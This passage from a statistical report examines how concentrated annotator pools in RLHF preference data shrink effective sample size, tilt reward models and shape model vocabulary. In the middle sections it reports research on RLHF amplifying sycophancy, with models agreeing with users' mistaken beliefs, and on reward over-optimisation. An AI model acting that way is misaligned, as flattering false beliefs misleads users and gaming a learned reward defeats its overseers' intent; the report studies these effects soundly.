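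Time limits can also bring back some of the effects of payment by the task. Victoria's client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. A slower worker on a good hourly rate could then earn nothing for a finished task. In the union's survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work.

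How long workers stay has probably changed the most. Anthropic's select workers stayed throughout the research, whereas in recent accounts workers can lose access without warning. Outlier closed the account of circe's friend without telling him what he had done wrong. Bianet spoke to a man whose team of 30 had worked for two years on a project for Yandex, the Russian technology company, before learning by email that it was over.

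Sudden endings like these limit how much any one person can contribute, so they should reduce concentration. Tripling a workforce should also reduce it if the newcomers get a fair share of the tasks. But when tasks are taken within seconds, the expansion may mostly benefit the people who are fastest and can watch the screen longest. These accounts come from a few individuals and a small survey, and none includes the number of labels each person supplied, so they cannot show which effect is larger.

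## What does concentration do to the statistics of preference data?

When a few people supply most of the comparisons, the labels are not independent, because each person's habits affect all of their labels. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons can then hold far less information about people in general than its size suggests.

### A label as the sum of three parts

Take a single trait, such as a preference for longer responses. Record a 1 each time an annotator picks the longer of two responses and a 0 each time they pick the shorter one. Each label is then

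label = μ + a + e

where μ is the rate at which the whole population picks the longer response. The second term, a, is the annotator effect, a stable tendency of one person that shifts all of that person's labels. The third, e, is noise, which covers everything else, including the particular prompt and lapses of attention. Statisticians call a a random effect because they treat the annotators as draws from a larger population, in which the effects average zero.

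The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variance in labels that comes from differences between annotators. A ρ of 0.05 corresponds to mild differences. If people on average pick the longer response half the time, the rate at which each annotator picks it has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of people would pick it between 39% and 61% of the time.

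An annotator's tendencies affect pairwise comparisons only if they favour one response over the other. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of how people rate emotional text written by eight AI systems, had three raters whose average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. If these three had compared pairs instead, the second rater's generosity would have had no effect, because it would have raised both responses equally. A preference for one kind of response would still have affected the comparisons.

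### How many independent labels a dataset holds

The dataset's estimate of μ is the average of its n labels. The noise differs from label to label, so it shrinks as n grows. Annotator effects shrink only as the number of people grows, because a person's thousandth label carries the same tendency as the first. If σ² is the total variance of one label and S is the sum of the squared label shares, then

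variance of the average = σ² × (ρS + (1 − ρ)/n)

If every label had come from a different person, the variance would be σ²/n. The ratio of the two is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + ρ(nS − 1))

When every annotator supplies the same number of labels, m, nS equals m and the design effect becomes the textbook 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to test prompts that share templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one.

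When workers contribute unequal numbers of labels, using the average number per person in the textbook formula overestimates the effective sample size. The average worker in Anthropic's red-team data made 120 attacks, but most attacks came from people who made many more, so nS, the average weighted by each worker's number of attacks, is at least 504. If the within-worker correlation ρ is 0.05, using the simple average gives the equivalent of about 5,600 independent attacks, while using nS gives at most about 1,490.

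If n grows while the shares stay the same, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of 1/(ρS), which is the effective number of annotators, 1/S, divided by ρ. The table shows how quickly a dataset approaches this ceiling when all annotators are equally active.

| Annotators | ρ | 10,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 385 | 398 | 400 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 5,130 | 9,130 | 10,000 |
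| 20 | 0.10 | 196 | 200 | 200 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 3,450 | 4,780 | 5,000 |

If the correlation ρ between labels from the same annotator is 0.05, 10,000 comparisons from 20 annotators estimate the population's preference for long answers to within about 5 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. Treating the labels as independent would give a margin of 1 point. Another 90,000 comparisons from the same 20 annotators add the equivalent of 13 independent labels. With 500 annotators, the margin for 10,000 comparisons is 1.4 points.

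Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data had at most about 31 effective annotators. For a trait on which labels from the same annotator have a correlation (ρ) of 0.05, its 162,000 comparisons would carry no more information than about 620 independent ones.

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a model in which several people rate each dialogue. Its formula for the reliability of the average score divides both the variance between raters and the remaining noise by the number of raters, so adding a rater reduces both. An extra label from someone already in the pool reduces only the noise.

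Tests on real reward models are consistent with this but don't confirm it. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on growing portions of four public preference datasets. Accuracy on held-out data from the same source kept rising, but a larger training set often didn't improve accuracy on a broader benchmark. Training on 10,000 examples from one dataset, SafeRLHF, gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's. The concentration of Anthropic's labels may have contributed, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and methods of collecting judgements. Shen, Sharma and Qin attribute the result to dataset composition in general.

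### How large is the intraclass correlation?

The value of 0.05 is an assumption. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among the annotators who label training data for RLHF. The nearest substitutes come from smaller studies in which several people judged the same material.

The closest match is *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which seven undergraduates each chose the short story they preferred in 60 pairs. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length, such as GPT-5, and the other from a model without that training, such as GPT-4o. The pairs covered three match-ups between models, with 20 pairs in each. For each match-up, the researchers fitted a logistic model with random effects for story pair and reader, so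 the reader effect measures how far that person leans towards or away from the reasoning model.

For overall preference, the variance between readers was 0.22, 0.49 and 0.58 in the three match-ups. A logistic model has a built-in noise variance of about 3.29, so these figures give intraclass correlations of 0.06, 0.13 and 0.15. The formula for effective sample size uses labels of 0 and 1, for which the correlations are lower, roughly 0.05 to 0.11. The illustrative 0.05 is therefore at the bottom of the measured range, and using 0.10 instead would halve the ceilings.

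In a small demonstration from the same study, seven readers cast 140 votes between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and GPT-5 won 60% of them. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the story pairs but kept the same readers, GPT-5 came out ahead at least 99.9% of the time. Once they allowed for differences between readers, the 95% interval for its win rate ran from 43% to 78%, which includes an even split. With 20 votes per reader and a ρ of about 0.10, the formula gives the 140 votes the same statistical weight as about 50 independent ones.

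Seven people are too few to estimate a variance well. Fiction is also a matter of taste, so readers may differ more about stories than annotators do about tasks such as instructions for removing a stain. But the researchers picked these seven from 70 applicants at one university, partly for their English, so they are probably more alike than members of the public.

The published analysis of variance in *Two Emojis of Difference* allows a second estimate, because it separates how generous each rater was from how much each rater favoured particular systems. From those figures, raters' leanings towards particular systems account for about 10% of the variance in the difference between one rater's scores for two systems, which is the quantity a preference comparison would capture. This estimate comes from three raters, so it is even rougher than one from seven.

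Ratings on a scale show larger effects, because an annotator's generosity doesn't cancel out. *Who and What?* (2026) re-analysed POPQUORN, a public dataset of text ratings. The original analysis allowed only for differences between the texts, and gave the average rating a standard error of 0.053. Adding a term for each annotator raised the standard error to 0.180, which made the variance of the estimate nearly 12 times as large. The average hardly changed, from 2.10 to 2.09, so ignoring the annotators had mainly made the result look more certain than it was.

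Stable differences between annotators also appear in more factual work, such as *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020), models that gave each annotator a personal offset beat models that ignored annotators in every test except the one where the test annotators were absent from the training data, so their offsets were unknown. Letting annotators differ in more complicated ways did not improve the results further.

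### How one person's habit enters the reward

The effective sample size describes how uncertain an average is, but not the direction of its error. In any one dataset, the habits of the people who did most of the labelling determine that direction.

Suppose one annotator supplies 24% of the labels and picks the longer response 80% of the time, while everyone else is indifferent to length. The pooled rate is

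0.24 × 0.80 + 0.76 × 0.50 = 0.572

When 57.2% of the pooled labels favour the longer of two equally good answers, the difference in their Bradley-Terry scores is the log-odds, ln(0.572/0.428), or 0.29. A reward model that fits the data will therefore score the longer answer 0.29 higher, although 76% of the labels came from people with no preference about length. If the annotator who prefers long answers had supplied 2% of the labels instead of 24%, the pooled rate would have been 50.6% and the difference in score 0.02.

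An 80% habit is plausible. One of the seven story readers chose the reasoning model in 80% of pairs, while another chose it in only 37%. Annotators with less extreme habits can also shift the pooled rate. At a ρ of 0.05, a randomly chosen person with 24% of the labels would typically move it by about 2.7 points in either direction. If 24 people supplied 1% each, their habits would partly cancel and the typical shift would be about half a point.

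Collecting more labels in the same proportions does not change the 57.2%. In this respect a labeller's habit differs from random error, which reward models tolerate well. Shen and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random 30% of their training examples, and the reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Random swaps move every preference towards an even split but rarely reverse one. If 80% of labels favour a response, swapping 30% of them at random leaves 62% in favour. Random swaps also don't create a preference for length where none existed, because as many switch the label to the shorter response as to the longer one.

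Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same calculation for a different cause, the possibility that distressing work shifts annotators' judgements. In their model, the shift in the pooled rate is the fraction of labels affected times the size of the change. Correlation between labels doesn't alter this shift, only how precisely it can be measured. The distress effect is a hypothesis, and they have no evidence yet that it occurs in preference data, but the arithmetic holds for any stable habit.

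### Why training on the reward can enlarge the tilt

A 57% preference for long answers in the data need not produce a model that writes long answers 57% of the time. If training finds the exact optimum, with β as the weight of the penalty that holds the language model near its starting point, the odds of a long answer over a short one are multiplied by

e^(difference in score / β)

Suppose the starting model writes long and short answers equally often. With the penalty weight β at 1, the trained model writes long answers 57% of the time, the same as the pooled rate. That figure rises to 81% with β at 0.2 and 95% with β at 0.1. For the annotator with 2% of the labels, it is only 56% even with β at 0.1. A light penalty can therefore turn a modest preference for long answers in the labels into a model that almost always writes them, and concentration determines how large the initial preference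 can be.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when that behaviour correlates with higher exponentially weighted reward among the starting model's own answers. They also analyse a simpler method, in which the language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Only the ranking of the answers matters here, so if they differ only in length, keeping the best of four yields a long answer 94% of the time whether the gap in score is 0.29 or 0.02. Real answers differ in many other ways, so a small score gap due to length decides only the close cases.

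Their experiments concern agreement with a user's mistaken belief, and don't identify annotators. For each prompt containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they split the prompts by which kind of answer scored higher and increased N, agreement became more common where the reward favoured it and less common elsewhere, as the theory predicts.

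Concentrated labelling could also plausibly lead to a shared bias through sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards sycophantic answers is strongest when annotators judge answers to their own prompts, as Anthropic's early workers did. The conjecture remains untested.

The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so the percentages above are limits, not forecasts. The formula also leaves out some ways that optimisation can go wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a model's score on the learned reward kept rising after its score on a stand-in for the true reward had begun to fall.

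A majority for long answers also doesn't guarantee them a higher average score. Shapira and colleagues show that the difference in average score depends on the average log-odds, in which a few lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose long answers win 57.2% of the time on nine-tenths of prompts and 5% of the time on the rest, where the user has asked for one word. They still win 52% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is slightly negative.

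### When the formula matters

If ρ is zero, the effective sample size equals n however few people did the work. Concentration therefore does no statistical harm on questions that every competent annotator would answer the same way. The harm varies between traits within the same dataset. The story readers also answered five narrower questions, such as which story showed more empathy, and the estimated intraclass correlation ranged from about 0.01 to 0.22 across all questions and match-ups. All seven readers agreed on their overall preference in three of the 60 pairs.

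The formula also assumes that the annotators stand in for a wider population. If a developer instead wants a model that follows the judgement of 20 trained reviewers, their tendencies are the target, and more labels from them do bring the estimate closer to it. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, which had three raters and eight systems, the result depended on this choice. When tested against ordinary noise, the differences between the systems had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, so they were clear for those three people. If the raters represent a larger public, the right comparison is with their disagreements about which systems were better. That test gave a p-value of 0.76, so the same ratings showed no detectable difference for people in general.

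Another assumption is that annotators are independent, which is a weak assumption when they come from similar backgrounds. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) compared groups of crowdworkers who had labelled the same Wikipedia comments. Native speakers of English labelled 16.9% of comments toxic and 23.2% aggressive, compared with 11.8% and 16.1% for non-native speakers. Adding more people from one group reduces the effect of their individual quirks but not of the tendencies they share.

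Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate how much such clustering could shrink the effective sample. In their example, 1,000 workers give one label each but work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 within each group, which gives an effective sample of 48. No individual is prolific, so a top-k share would not detect the problem. If every annotator in a pool has the same habit, comparing annotators doesn't reveal it either, and ρ looks small even though the average is wrong.

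Finally, the formula applies to an overall average, but many questions are about differences. In Anthropic's red-team study, Ganguli and colleagues wanted to know which models were easier to attack, and worried that a few prolific or unusually skilled workers had distorted the answer. Workers did differ in skill, so the researchers refitted the results with a random intercept for each worker, which is the annotator effect a in the model above. They also controlled for each worker's platform and the harmfulness of the attempted attack. The main findings held. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no clear trend with size.

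Random assignment probably explains much of this. Workers did not choose which model they attacked, so a skilled worker made every type of model look somewhat worse, and the comparison between types remained valid. A random intercept would not account for a worker whose methods succeeded against one type of model in particular. Accounting for this kind of difference erased the apparent gaps between systems in *Two Emojis of Difference*.

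The refit also tested conclusions about models, but it did not settle whether the workers' preferences were a sound basis for training. One of its two outcomes was the worker's own rating of the attack, and other people often disagreed with these ratings. On a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement between the attacker and three reviewers was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The other outcome was a harmlessness score from a reward model that Anthropic had trained on comparisons by the same pool of workers. If the 50 most prolific workers had shared a narrow idea of harm, the score would have reflected it, and adjusting for individual workers could not have removed it.

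## Do models learn the habits of individual annotators?

When one annotator supplies a large share of a dataset, that person's habits shift the averages a model learns. The model may also learn to recognise that person's work and use their habits to predict labels. It would then appear accurate when tested on more of the same person's work but do worse on other people's.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for this effect in three datasets that test language understanding. Crowdworkers wrote the questions, and the datasets recorded who wrote each one. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model has to decide which. For OpenBookQA, they turned scientific facts into multiple-choice questions. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote multiple-choice questions linking two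 everyday concepts.

| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Most prolific annotator's share | Top-5 share | Effective number of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 9.6% | 22% | at most 67 |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 24% | 53% | at most 12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 17.1% | 70% | at most 10 |

The effective numbers of annotators are again upper bounds. Those for the two multiple-choice datasets are below WebGPT's 18, and MNLI's is close to the 77 for Anthropic's red-team data.

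### Can a model use or guess an annotator's identity?

Geva and colleagues trained BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018, on each dataset twice, the second time with a code for the annotator at the start of every example. With the code, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain may be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the other two probably are not.

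Identifying who wrote an example helps a model only if that person's habits reveal something about the label. Suppose one MNLI worker writes most contradictions by adding the word "never", while another uses the word in examples of all three labels. A model given the writer's identity can treat "never" as strong evidence of contradiction in the first worker's examples and ignore it in the second's. On MNLI, adding the writer's identity improved accuracy by only 1.6 points, but this removed about 9% of the model's errors.

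Models in ordinary use don't receive an annotator code, so the researchers also tested whether BERT could identify people from the text alone. They trained it to attribute each example to one of the dataset's five most prolific annotators or to "other". They measured its performance with F1, which is high only if the model finds most of a person's examples and rarely credits that person with someone else's. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 for the five CommonsenseQA annotators and was 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. On MNLI, it was below 0.5 for all five annotators.

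It is easier to score well on this measure for people who wrote a larger share of the examples. A classifier that credited every example to one person would score 0.29 for CommonsenseQA's most prolific annotator and about 0.17 for MNLI's, but that difference accounts for only part of the gap. MNLI wasn't short of training examples either, since its most prolific annotator wrote about 38,600, 20 times as many as CommonsenseQA's. The test doesn't show whether BERT recognised people by their style or by the subjects they wrote about.

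### Testing on people the model has not seen

Developers usually split a dataset at random, so the same people's work appears in both the training and test data. Geva and colleagues made new splits in which no annotator appeared in both. Some splits held out everything that one of the five most prolific annotators had written, and others held out the work of five people who had each written little. They compared the model's accuracy on each held-out set with its accuracy on a random split of the same size.

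On OpenBookQA, accuracy on all five groups of minor contributors was 12 to 23 points lower on average than on the random splits. These groups had written only about 45 to 130 questions each, and the results varied considerably between runs, but all five differences were in the same direction. The other two datasets showed no clear pattern, with differences ranging from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5 on CommonsenseQA, and from a loss of 4.6 to a gain of 2.5 on MNLI.

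When the researchers held out one prolific annotator at a time, accuracy fell in only seven of 15 cases. Holding out the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA lowered accuracy by less than a point. But some annotators write easier questions than others, and a model can do well on those even if it hasn't seen the annotator's work before.

To test whether the held-out person's questions were hard or just unfamiliar, the researchers moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's examples into the training set, replacing an equal number of others. The model's accuracy should rise sharply if it had depended on knowing the person's habits, but change little if the questions were simply hard. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most prolific annotators on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but barely changed on MNLI.

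Some of that rise may have come from repetition. Someone who writes more than a thousand questions probably returns to the same ideas, so examples moved into training could resemble those left in the test set. In either case, a random split would overstate how well the model handles questions from new annotators.

### Why MNLI largely escaped

Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI was less affected because its annotation work was spread more evenly and the dataset was much larger. If no one supplies more than a tenth of the examples, a shortcut that works for one person fails on most of the data, so training favours patterns that hold for many people. A larger dataset also gives the model more examples to learn the task from. Giving the model the annotator code improved accuracy on MNLI, which shows that its annotators did have habits that revealed answers, but the model didn't need to learn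 a particular person's habits to do well on that person's examples.

Three datasets are too few to show whether size or an even spread of work protects a model from learning annotators' habits, because the dataset with the most evenly spread work was also 36 times as large as the next largest. The difference matters for preference data such as Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which was large but had at most about 31 effective annotators. That dataset may have been large enough if size protects a model, but if the spread of work matters more, it falls between MNLI and the two datasets where the model came to rely on individual annotators.

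### From writing questions to choosing answers

These annotators wrote the text that the model learned from, whereas a preference label is a single click. The responses being compared come from a language model, so they don't carry the annotator's style. Customers, rather than annotators, wrote the prompts for most of the InstructGPT comparisons. Unless contractors specialised in certain topics, the reward model's input contained no information about who made each choice, so the model could learn only an average of the contractors' habits, weighted by how many labels each person supplied.

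When crowdworkers also write the prompts, as Anthropic's and Meta's did, the prompts give the reward model clues about who is labelling. For example, one annotator might ask about cooking and pick the longer answer 80% of the time, while another asks about software and picks the shorter answer 80% of the time. A reward model that links length to topic will correctly predict 80% of these two people's future choices. But if a third person with no preference about length asks about cooking, the model will still predict the longer answer and be right only half the time. More data from the first two annotators would not reveal the problem. In this respect, Anthropic's early data is more like the datasets that Geva and colleagues studied than OpenAI's is.

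The model's age also limits how widely the result applies. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, less than a tenth of the smallest InstructGPT model's count. A larger model learns more before fine-tuning, so it may rely less on an annotator's shortcuts. But it can also memorise more, and may be better at recognising a person from a few sentences. The 2019 results can't show which effect is stronger.

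### Annotators' habits in preference data

Few public preference datasets record who gave each label, but recent studies test parts of the question on data that does identify people.

Annotators differ consistently in how they explain their labels, as well as in which labels they choose. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines a natural language inference dataset in which four people labelled the same sentence pairs and gave their reasons. One chose "neutral" more often than the others, another chose "contradiction" most often, and their explanations differed in style. Liu and colleagues compared groups by age as well as by language, and found that annotators over 30 labelled 15.1% of comments toxic, compared with 12.5% for younger annotators. These studies examine individual habits and the make-up of the pool, but neither tests what happens when a few people do most of the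 labelling.

Changing the pool of annotators can change the labels considerably. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent, which reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The inconsistency leaned in particular directions rather than being purely random.

The closest parallel to adding an annotator code is *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), which used PRISM, a dataset in which participants talked to models and rated the answers from 0 to 100. Raj trained one reward model on everyone's preferences, then fitted a straight line for each of 1,394 participants to convert the model's scores into that person's ratings. He pulled the line towards the average for the whole group when a person had given few ratings. On ratings held out from the fitting, the typical error fell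 from 25.5 points to 23.3, or 8.6%.

Knowing who the annotator was did not help predict which of two answers they would prefer. Accuracy was 68.3% with and without the personal lines, because a rising straight line never changes the order of two scores. Most of the improvement in predicting ratings came from learning how generously each person rated, which cancels out when comparing two answers rated by the same person. The method therefore shows that annotators rate differently, but can't show whether a reward model learns an individual's taste in answers.

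Raj also tested whether six personal characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, could replace knowing who each participant was. Only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in participants' baseline ratings. Recruiting a demographically balanced pool would therefore do little to balance this kind of habit, because ratings vary far more within these groups than between them.

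Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested models that could infer things about people only from the text, without a code for each person. They used PRISM and the English-language part of Community Alignment. In both datasets, people wrote the prompts and chose between the answers. The researchers trained a reward model on each of 25 random subsets of the data, with each comparison included in 20 subsets and left out of five. Their memorisation score is the average probability that the model gave to the person's choice when the comparison was in the training data, minus the average when it was not. They left out whole people at a time, so the score also reflects what the model learned from the same person's other comparisons.

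They then looked for features of the comparisons that predicted high scores. In Community Alignment, the user's characteristics were among the strongest predictors, mainly because the model did badly on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. This group's English and choice of topics did not differ from other users', but unlike them, nearly all of its members had joined in a second wave of recruitment meant to bring in more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised this group trait through the group's prompts and preferences.

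This result is the closest of these to Geva and colleagues' third experiment, but it concerns who was in the pool. The two datasets had about 1,400 and 770 users, and a whole group shared the feature that mattered. The scores also varied more within one person's comparisons than between people, which suggests that the model was not mainly memorising individuals. In PRISM, user characteristics had only a modest effect, and the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. The researchers' reward model had one billion parameters, and a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions. They found associations but didn't establish what caused the memorisation.

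### Did feedback workers teach models to say "delve"?

Since 2022, readers have noticed that chatbots overuse certain words, and many have blamed the people who rated the chatbots' answers. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words whose use had risen sharply without an obvious cause and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. They found 21, including "delves", which rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024.

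They then looked for a cause and found that the words were not unusually common in the text collections they checked as stand-ins for training data. ChatGPT's abstracts were much more predictable to Llama 2's chat version, which has had fine-tuning and human-feedback training, than to the base version. This is consistent with an effect of human feedback, though either kind of training could have caused it. People in India who were asked to choose between abstracts with and without the words showed no significant overall preference.

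Juzek and Ward checked collections of English from many countries and found no support for the popular explanation that feedback workers came from places where the words are common, such as Nigeria. But most of the collections held only about a million words. If "delve" were as rare there as in the 2020 abstracts, a collection of that size would contain it less than once on average, so the check could easily have missed a real difference.

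Juzek and Ward (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the same 9,853 PubMed abstracts to find which words became more common after the model's later training. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire feedback workers in poorer countries. Participants chose between pairs of abstracts that were similar in content and length but differed in how many of these words they contained.

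Participants preferred the abstracts with more of the words by 52.4% to 47.6%. The researchers report this as significant, but their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. They also fitted a model that allowed for differences between participants and between abstracts, but they tested its estimate against zero instead of against an even split. Its standard error, calculated from the published figures, is about 1.6 percentage points, so the lead of 2.4 points over an even split is about 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

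A preference this small could matter if it is real, because training with a light penalty enlarges it. With β at 0.1, a model that started by using both styles equally often would use the preferred one 72% of the time at the training optimum.

The experiment did not settle why people might prefer these words. Juzek and Ward suggest that feedback workers may share a dialect or be younger than most readers, since nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Or hurried workers may skim unfamiliar text and treat certain words as signs of quality. The experiment was poorly suited to testing the last idea because the researchers removed 187 of the 400 participants, most for failing attention checks, and those people may have been the most like hurried workers.

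More recent work finds the change in vocabulary in models from several companies. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, compared the base and instruction-following versions of models from six families, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral. They gave each model the first halves of 42,000 abstracts and compared its continuations with the originals. In every family, the instruction-following version showed a larger shift in vocabulary than the base version, from 1.19 times as large for Llama to 1.73 times for Falcon. Words such as "furthermore", "additionally" and "crucial" ranked high. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, used the same six families and report that their results agree with earlier findings.

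Neither comparison can show that human judgements caused the shift, because the later versions were also trained on example answers, and Ming and colleagues say their measure doesn't separate the two. Even if human feedback is responsible, the similarity across families suggests that a few prolific individuals aren't the cause, since six developers are unlikely to have each hired a handful of people with the same quirks. A shared cause is more likely, such as similar workers, similar working conditions, or developers training their models on text from one another's models.

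The dialect of the training text doesn't show whether models learn individual annotators' habits either. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that American forms made up about 83% of the matched word variants in public human-feedback data. But most of the text in such data comes from models, and the same imbalance appears in the text used for pretraining, so researchers can infer little from it about the annotators' own English. To find out whether a model uses a word often because of a few heavy contributors, they would need the original comparisons, with a code for each annotator.

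## Do reward models trained on a few annotators predict what other people prefer?

Because OpenAI knew which contractor had made each comparison in the InstructGPT data, Ouyang and colleagues could test whether a reward model predicts the preferences of people it wasn't trained on. They divided their team of about 40 contractors into five groups that had each supplied roughly the same amount of data. They trained a reward model with six billion parameters on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had served as the test group. Geva and colleagues used the same kind of split, called annotator-disjoint, to test their models on unseen people.

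The reward models predicted 69.6% (±0.9) of the choices made by held-out contractors, compared with 72.4% (±0.4) for contractors in the training set. The paper's appendix assigns these figures to the opposite groups, but the main text describes a small decrease for held-out contractors, which makes more sense. Both results are fairly good, since random guessing would score 50% and contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The 2.8-point drop is also much smaller than the 12 to 23 points that Geva and colleagues' model lost on OpenBookQA questions from minor contributors.

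An average can still hide a large failure on a few kinds of question. The reward models may have been slightly worse at predicting the held-out contractors' preferences on every kind of prompt. But the same drop would appear if they had predicted both groups equally well on 94% of comparisons and learned the opposite of the held-out contractors' preference on the other 6%. OpenAI reported that 6.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained sensitive content and 7.7% asked for opinions. An outside population could therefore disagree with the team on most sensitive prompts and lower the average by only about three points.

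The held-out contractors were also colleagues of the people in the training set. OpenAI had selected the whole team partly for agreeing with its researchers about which answers were better and which text was sensitive, and it answered the team's questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 team members who filled in a survey about their backgrounds, about three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 89% had a university degree. The test shows that the reward models did not depend on particular members of this team, but it can't show how well they would predict the choices of people unlike the team, such as a retired person who left school at 16. The test also didn't vary the number of people, since every model learned from about four-fifths of the team's data.

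In its other, slightly stronger test, OpenAI hired separate labellers from the same vendors to compare the finished models. These labellers had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They ranked the models much as the training contractors did, and strongly preferred all the InstructGPT models to GPT-3.

That was an easy judgement, however. OpenAI's labellers chose the largest InstructGPT model's answer over GPT-3's 85% of the time, and GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction at all. People who disagree about tone or politics can still agree that an answer should address the question. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

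### Few annotators and similar annotators

A small pool may have unusual tastes by chance, while a pool of similar people may have them however large it is. Take the rate at which people prefer longer answers. If the annotators are random draws from the group a developer recruits from, and each has supplied enough labels for noise to be negligible, then

expected squared error = (group average − public average)² + variance of annotator effects / effective number of annotators

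Concentration affects only the last term, and recruiting more people from the same group doesn't change the first.

The table below uses the earlier example, in which annotators' rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. It assumes that the recruited group's average differs from the public's by 5 points, about the gap between native and non-native speakers in Liu and colleagues' toxicity labels.

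| Where the annotators come from | Typical error with 20 equally active annotators | Typical error with 500 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole public | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| One group, 5 points from the public | 5.6 points | 5.0 points |

Twenty people drawn from the whole public give a better estimate than 500 from the one group. With these numbers, the group difference becomes the larger source of error once there are more than five effective annotators. WebGPT had at most 18, so its typical chance error would be at least 2.6 points. A 5-point gap between its contractors and the public could easily have caused more error than the small size of the team.

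The PRISM dataset can be used to test the two effects separately. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. In the first turn of each conversation, participants rated answers from up to four models. The researchers had a US sample that roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. They repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from it, picked the model each group had rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model would have suited the whole sample. They did the same with groups of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over.

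Smaller random groups more often chose a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 men also chose worse for the population than random groups of 100, so a group's makeup mattered as well as its size. Groups of 100 white people chose better for the population on average than random groups of 100, but their choices left non-white people worse off, which the average rating alone would hide.

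No group could have found a model that suited most people. The model that Americans chose most often was the favourite only 45% of the time, even though participants compared at most four models at once. Kirk and colleagues also had these groups choose among finished models and didn't train a reward model. A reward model must score answers that nobody has judged, so the effects may be larger or smaller in training.

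Rankings also varied with where participants lived. Compared with the overall ranking, one Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia and one Mistral model rose seven among participants in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since even random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings of the leading models. But preferences also differed among people who asked the same thing. In Kirk and colleagues' study, 14 participants, half of them religious, opened with a question like "Does God exist?" and disagreed about which answers were good.

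### Reward models tested on other countries and groups

PRISM also allows a test closer to OpenAI's, but with people from many countries. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, tested two public reward models trained on broad preference data, one from the OpenAssistant project and one from Tülu 3. They measured how often each model picked the answer that participants in seven countries had rated higher. They also trained each model further on preferences from one country at a time and tested it on other people from that country.

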